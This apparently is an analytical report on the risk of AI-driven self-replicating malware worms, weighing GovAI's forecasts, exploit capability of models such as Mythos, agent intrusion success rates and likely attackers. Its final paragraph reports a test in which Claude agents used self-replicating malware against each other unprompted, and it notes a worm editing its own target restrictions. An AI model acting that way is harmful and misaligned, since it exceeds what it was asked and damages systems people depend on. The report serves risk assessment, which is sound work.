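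Several experts thought that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because the best ones could get around them. Stopping the less skilled could still remove much of the added risk, since most of the new attackers in GovAI's scenario are individuals with moderate skills. Others doubted that four months would be long enough. Open-source maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, which supports this doubt.

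The median expert expected AI to reach the level of capability in GovAI's scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. When they answered, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now say both forecasts appear conservative.

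They do not think AI has reached that level yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it. Z.ai's founder expected the company to release an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026. If it does, and the model is good enough at writing exploits, the capability could arrive more than two years before the earlier of the two forecasts.

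The AISI result supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question, because breaking into one test network is different from building an exploit that works on 10 million machines. A direct test would follow GovAI's definition by giving moderately skilled hackers a model for three months in a controlled setting and counting how many succeed.

### One rare exploit or many ordinary weaknesses

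The Toronto worm relied on known flaws and configuration mistakes rather than an elite exploit. If that also works in real networks, an attacker can skip developing such an exploit, which GovAI considers the main obstacle, and models that are already public may be capable enough for the attack.

NotPetya fits GovAI's argument less well than WannaCry does. It spread mainly through stolen login details, and GovAI estimates that it did ten times as much damage as WannaCry. The Shai-Hulud worms also used stolen logins and needed no exploit.

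However, both had another way to reach many organisations quickly. NotPetya arrived through a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and Shai-Hulud through a public registry of software packages. The Toronto worm started inside the network it attacked and never had to cross from one organisation to another. It was also slow, as each copy produced a new one only about every four days. On present evidence, ordinary weaknesses could allow serious damage inside one poorly defended organisation, but a fast global outbreak probably still needs an elite exploit or a trusted channel such as a software update.

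The autumn attacks show that agents can get into real organisations through familiar weaknesses, but suggest that such attempts often fail. Vapor Panda planted malware at nine of more than 200 targets, or less than 5%. At that rate, a worm would have to attack more than 22 organisations from each one it infected to keep growing. The comparison is rough because foreign ministries may be better defended than most targets, and the group may have chosen not to plant malware everywhere it could.

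Researchers could help decide between the two views by repeating the Toronto experiment with fewer weak machines, active monitoring and firewalls between separate organisations. If each copy still produced more than one new copy with the same share of weak machines as real companies have, ordinary weaknesses would be enough for the malware to keep spreading. Agencies that respond to real intrusions could also help by publishing how many targets the agents attacked, how many they entered and which weaknesses they used. CISA refers to "numerous" incidents without giving these figures, which are needed to settle the question.

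The two dangers could also occur together. A worm with an elite exploit could spread quickly among unpatched machines and use a model to look for other ways into patched ones. GovAI's estimate does not cover this case, so it may understate the total risk from worms that involve AI.

### Who would release such malware

According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals. Those goals are therefore a reasonable guide to who would want a worm that directs itself.

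Ransomware gangs often have little use for a worm, because they need victims who can pay and have to negotiate with each of them. A worm that locked 50,000 machines would produce far more victims than a gang could deal with, many of them too poor to be worth the effort. It would also attract the police, and every new infection would give analysts another chance to capture a copy.

A worm that can edit its own code is also hard to restrain. A gang that wanted to spare hospitals, or companies in its own country, could not rely on a list of forbidden targets, because the worm might edit the list, as the Toronto worm did.

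Agentic frameworks now give criminals much of the scale of a worm without these problems. One operator can attack hundreds of organisations at once and stop at any time. The FBI says some attackers use no conventional malware and instead take over the accounts and access tokens that programs use, because that activity blends in with normal business.

Spreading makes more sense when having many machines is itself valuable. Halstead and Righetti mention Storm Worm, which assembled a botnet that attacked anti-spam websites and security companies. A worm can also reach machines that are not exposed to the internet, and one with its own model would keep working if police seized its operators' servers. Criminals who lose access to hosted models or rented servers may come to value that independence more.

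Government spies usually want to stay unnoticed in a few chosen places, so a closely supervised agent suits them better than a worm. But NotPetya, a sabotage attack that GovAI attributes to Russia, caused great damage far outside Ukraine, and a government at war might accept that risk again. There are few such cases to judge from, which may be why GovAI's respondents disagreed so much about states.

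Individuals are the hardest group to predict. Those who released worms around 2000 often had no business to protect, and there are far more individual hackers than states or organised gangs. However, someone who can develop an elite exploit today could probably sell it or find well-paid legal work. GovAI's history shows that many people were once willing to release worms, but it is uncertain whether as many would now.

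A worm could also start without anyone deciding to release one. In Anthropic's August 2026 test, Claude agents used self-replicating malware against each other when their instructions conflicted, though nobody had asked them to. The researchers had created the conflict on purpose, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary work. But a company that runs several agents on the same code could easily give them contradictory instructions by mistake. GovAI's model starts with a willing attacker, so its estimate excludes such accidents.
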